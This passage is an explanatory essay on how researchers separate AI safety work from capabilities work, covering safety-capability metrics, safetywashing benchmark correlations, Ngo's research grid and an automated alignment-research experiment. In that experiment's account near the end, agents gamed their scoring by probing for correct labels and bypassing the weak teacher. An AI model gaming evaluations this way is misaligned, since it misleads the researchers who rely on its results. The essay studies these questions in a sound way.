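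The evidence for a promise comes from private conversations. The same commenter reported that an Anthropic employee had said the company wanted to stay near the front of the field, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. A LessWrong writer later asked several employees about this, and some said it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities at the time.

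Moskovitz and Gwern understood Amodei in much the same way, so it is unlikely that one of them simply misunderstood him. But their accounts don't show whether Amodei was making a promise or describing a plan that could change. The plan did change, and if investors or staff had relied on it, Anthropic owed them an explanation even if it had never promised anything.

Releases may also come to matter more than papers for the speed of AI progress. In its roadmap, Anthropic says that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027. Customers with access to such a system could use it to advance capabilities even if Anthropic published nothing about how it was made.

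## Are there better ways to separate safety work from capabilities work?

Because a company's aims are hard to check, some researchers have tried to separate safety work from capabilities work by measuring what a method does to a model. Others classify a project by the risk it reduces or the kind of understanding it is meant to produce. These approaches classify RLHF and debate differently from Anthropic and from one another.

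### Measuring safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, asked safety researchers to measure how much each method they propose improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capability. They illustrated the reason by comparing two models with a baseline, model A. Model B does better than A on the safety metric and is no more capable, while model C does better on both. C therefore has a capabilities externality, and its effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more capable model may avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it. Someone who looked only at the safety metric might miss this and think B and C equally good.

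The aim is differential progress, so a method has to improve safety more than ordinary capability gains would. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the example of anomaly detection, in which a model identifies inputs unlike its training data. Image classifiers that recognise objects more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better. A method that improves anomaly detection only as much as this trend predicts makes a classifier no safer than ordinary gains in accuracy would. Some methods improve it more than the trend predicts, so differential progress is possible.

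Hendrycks and Mazeika expected training on people's preferences to make models more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Anthropic's RLHF tests only partly support this, since the training made large models more capable but small ones less capable. The A3 repair agent comes closer to improving safety without changing capabilities, because it made a small model less sycophantic with almost no change in its general ability.

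Hendrycks and Mazeika also rejected the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term problems. They saw plenty of neglected problems that don't require it, and expected the rest of the field to build stronger models anyway. On this view, a safety programme doesn't need Anthropic's capabilities category, although Anthropic's point about needing full access to a large model still applies.

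The test's two measurements have no common unit, so the "safety-capabilities ratio" that Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to improve can't be calculated and compared across projects. The test also doesn't account for what other people later do with an idea. For example, Anthropic's work on induction heads didn't change any model's scores, but it helped the designers of Hyena.

### Which safety benchmarks track capability?

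A safety metric is only useful for this purpose if it measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a matrix B with one row per model and one column per test. After rescaling each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, they found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This gave each model i a single score:

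capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between these scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capabilities score, and −100% means it ranks them in reverse. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
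|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge rates its conversation highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
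| MACHIAVELLI | It does less harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

About half the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested were closely tied to capability. A developer could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tracked capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave did not. More capable models were more sycophantic, so developers can't expect scaling to solve that problem.

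To interpret the figures, Ren and colleagues noted that pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. That standard is too low for correlations with a combined score, which smooths out the quirks of single tests and so correlates with each of them more strongly than they do with one another. The principal component explained 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests, which implies a typical correlation of about 84% (the square root of 0.708) between a capability test and the combined score. MT-Bench is close to 84%, so it looks like one more capability test by either standard. Chatbot Arena nearly reaches 67.5% but is well below 84%.

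Whether a test separates safety from capabilities can depend more on its metric than on its topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues point out that this score combines calibration error with the average of p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. If one model is right 70% of the time and another 99% of the time, and both report their confidence correctly, neither has any calibration error. But the average of p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the weaker model and about 0.01 for the stronger one, so the stronger model appears better calibrated. In their language-model tests, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with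 20.1% for calibration error alone.

These correlations compare different models, so they don't measure the effect of a research project, such as applying RLHF to one of those models. The companies that train the most capable models might also do the most careful alignment training, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench also had a 64.2% correlation with capability among base models, which haven't had chat training. A low correlation also proves little, since a benchmark that assigned random scores would have one too.

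Comparing the same model before and after training would come closer to measuring a project's effect. Ren and colleagues considered making this a norm, but they expected developers to ignore it once a benchmark became popular, and preferred benchmarks that exclude capability by design. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. When a co-author cited the study in a 2026 discussion, a reader asked for figures on newer models. That is a fair question, because developers have changed their training methods so much since those models were built that the old correlations may no longer hold.

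### Sorting by risk, or by the question a project asks

Another approach is to judge a project separately for each risk it might affect. Hendrycks and Mazeika offered researchers a worksheet for this, based on the formula risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability. At a chemical plant, safer chemicals reduce the hazard, building far from towns reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. They suggested that in AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness research reduces vulnerability.

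Applying this to RLHF gives a mixed result that a single label would hide. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to help with a crime, but it may do little about a model that behaves well only when people are watching. It can also add to competitive pressure by making products more valuable, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list that pressure among the causes of accidents. The worksheet doesn't combine these effects into a total, because the multiplication sign in their formula means only that the factors interact. They also give credit for indirect benefits, such as a better safety culture, and almost any project can claim some of those.

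In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and that the terms become confusing when people apply them to research. A discovery about neural networks may have uses that nobody foresaw. Researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is also disagree about which effects are good. And most machine learning research improves performance on narrow tasks, so it is neither alignment nor capabilities research in the sense that matters for AGI. Anthropic avoids the problem of unforeseen uses by sorting projects by aim, but people can still disagree about whether a project with a safety aim makes AI safer.

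Ngo proposed asking two other questions. One is whether the work concerns a model's average behaviour or its worst, which may be very rare and occur mainly when the model expects to escape detection. The other is whether researchers are trying to make something work (engineering), to explain a model's behaviour from the outside (behaviourist science) or to understand the thinking behind it (cognitivist science). The answers give a grid:

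| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scalable oversight, which includes debate, means supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided. AI control means preventing harm from models that may be misaligned. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Ngo would place work on a spectrum from capabilities research near the top left to alignment research near the bottom right.

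Ngo admitted that where he placed each field is subjective. A reviewer on LessWrong liked the questions but found "average" unclear, because it depends on which situations one averages over. The reviewer preferred to ask whether a method would still be good enough if even one failure were unacceptable. RLHF does badly by that standard, since developers usually improve it by finding failures and training again.

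The table below compares the approaches on three kinds of work. For measurement, it uses the correlations Ren and colleagues found for benchmarks associated with each kind.

| Work | Anthropic's category | Place in Ngo's grid | Benchmarks' correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Alignment capabilities | Engineering, pessimistic case | 62.1% (Chatbot Arena), 78.7% (MT-Bench) |
| Debate | Alignment capabilities | Behaviourist science, pessimistic case | 77.7% (GPQA), 88.8% (QuALITY) |
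| Mechanistic interpretability | Alignment science | Cognitivist science, pessimistic case | Not measured |

Anthropic puts RLHF and debate in the same category. Ngo's grid places debate a step closer to alignment, while the correlations make debate look more like capabilities research than RLHF does. The correlations are weakest as evidence here, because Ren and colleagues measured how well models alone answer the questions in GPQA (graduate-level science) and QuALITY (long texts). A debate experiment would use such questions to test whether a judge reaches the right answer with the debaters' help. Even so, a team that reported only higher accuracy on these questions would not have shown that it had improved oversight.

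Interpretability rates well under both Anthropic's categories and the grid, but measurement doesn't confirm this. Ren and colleagues left the field out because it had no well-established benchmarks, and a study that only explains a model changes neither the model's safety score nor its capability. Ngo expected interpretability to improve capabilities eventually, for instance by letting developers steer a network's internal activity for better performance.

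### Has "alignment research" lost its meaning?

By 2026 Ngo had given up on rescuing the term. *What just happened?* describes how researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic came to justify large gains in capability as steps towards alignment. At OpenAI, several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make a model more honest. Ngo, who joined the company in 2021, understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving helped start the company's first large language model, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and Ngo considers it important for the later Gemini models.

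Ngo's criticism of Anthropic begins with the company's first paper, which described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". In Ngo's view, Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making existing assistants safer. Ngo argues that the goal of making models helpful then merged alignment with capabilities research, and that the goal of making them harmless merged it with control over what models may say about politics. Christiano and others had defended RLHF as a first step towards methods that would let people verify AI behaviour. Ngo says those methods mostly never arrived, and that Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI.

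Ngo makes exceptions for the early interpretability research under Chris Olah and for a study of whether language models know what they know. Anthropic would count the first as alignment science, and the second resembles the honesty research it placed on the border between its two alignment categories. Most of the work he criticizes falls under alignment capabilities, so his history is a stronger argument against that category than against alignment science. However, he also objects to some of Anthropic's AI-written evaluations and red-teaming.

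The most substantial reply under *What just happened?* came from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. Marks agreed that many of Ngo's examples had sped up investment and capabilities, and that there is no natural boundary between the two kinds of research. But he thought this was nearly inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems, and a method that solves a deep problem will probably fix some of these faults too. The important question is whether the harm outweighed the benefit, and Marks thought Ngo had assumed that the benefit was near zero.

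He gave reasons to doubt this. Current models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't, in large part because they refrain from it. They write out reasoning that people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks whose results nobody can check automatically. Marks also defended studying RLHF before debate. Without a simple method to compare it with, researchers couldn't tell whether debate worked because of the debating or only because of the human labels it also used.

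Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He didn't think anyone could reliably estimate what would have happened without the alignment researchers, and he claimed only that people with strong incentives had reasoned badly about it. His reply doesn't refute Marks's main point. Ngo shows that labeling work as alignment doesn't guarantee it has a good effect, but not that the work did more harm than good, and he says he isn't confident that accelerating AI has been bad.

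Another way to sort research, raised in the same discussion, is to ask whether a company would do the work anyway. One commenter argued that companies will eventually fix any problem that is obvious and hurts their products, so safety researchers who fix it early gain little and may speed up deployment. Another replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on long before it is obvious enough for the world to pause until someone solves it. Marks agreed in part, saying that researchers with no particular interest in safety can often take over alignment work on commercial models. By this standard, much of alignment capabilities research adds less than its aim suggests.

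### Can AI agents do alignment research without advancing capabilities?

Ngo named automated alignment research as a current example of work that blurs the line, because an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how similar the two can be. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

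The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student one with 4 billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Wen and colleagues scored each training method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score when trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

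If the teacher scores 60% and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of it. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, with a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing and model costs. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings through a forum. They did better when each started from a different, loosely described research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas.

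The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods and submit unlimited answers for scoring, while the people were tuning known methods. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a programming task, they bypassed the weak teacher by running the code to see whether it worked. The best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data, but another top method gained only 0.5 points, within the margin of noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

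Anthropic would classify the agents' output as alignment capabilities research, but little in the set-up is specific to alignment. The agents need a problem, computing power and a score to improve. If someone replaced the score with a measure of training efficiency, the same agents would be doing capabilities research. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, presented the result as an early and tentative sign that AI research in general can be automated. The original problem also has a capabilities use, because a method that gets good performance out of weak supervision would help developers train models on any task that people can't label well.

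Some safety researchers want to deliberately speed up progress on the abilities that alignment research needs most, such as philosophical reasoning and judgement on questions without checkable answers. They argue that companies already work hard on programming and AI research, so outsiders add little there, while philosophy is neglected and easy to improve. They also expect limited spillover into other abilities. For example, a dataset of good philosophical arguments might improve a model's ethics without teaching it to design better neural networks, just as training it in a rare language needn't make it better at mathematics.

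Opponents reply that poor judgement on messy questions holds back capabilities research as well. They cite chain-of-thought prompting, which looked like a modest way of drawing out existing ability but helped lead to today's reasoning models. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as negotiating a pause. And they doubt that skill is the main obstacle to handing alignment research over to AI, since people would first need to trust the AI's motives.

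The supporters have the better case on narrow datasets, but the opponents have the better case on new training techniques, because other developers can easily apply them to other tasks. The two sides could settle part of the disagreement with the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. If training on philosophy improved a model's alignment research and left its performance on AI engineering unchanged, the training would be a B. If both improved, the supporters would have to show that the extra help with alignment was worth the lost time.
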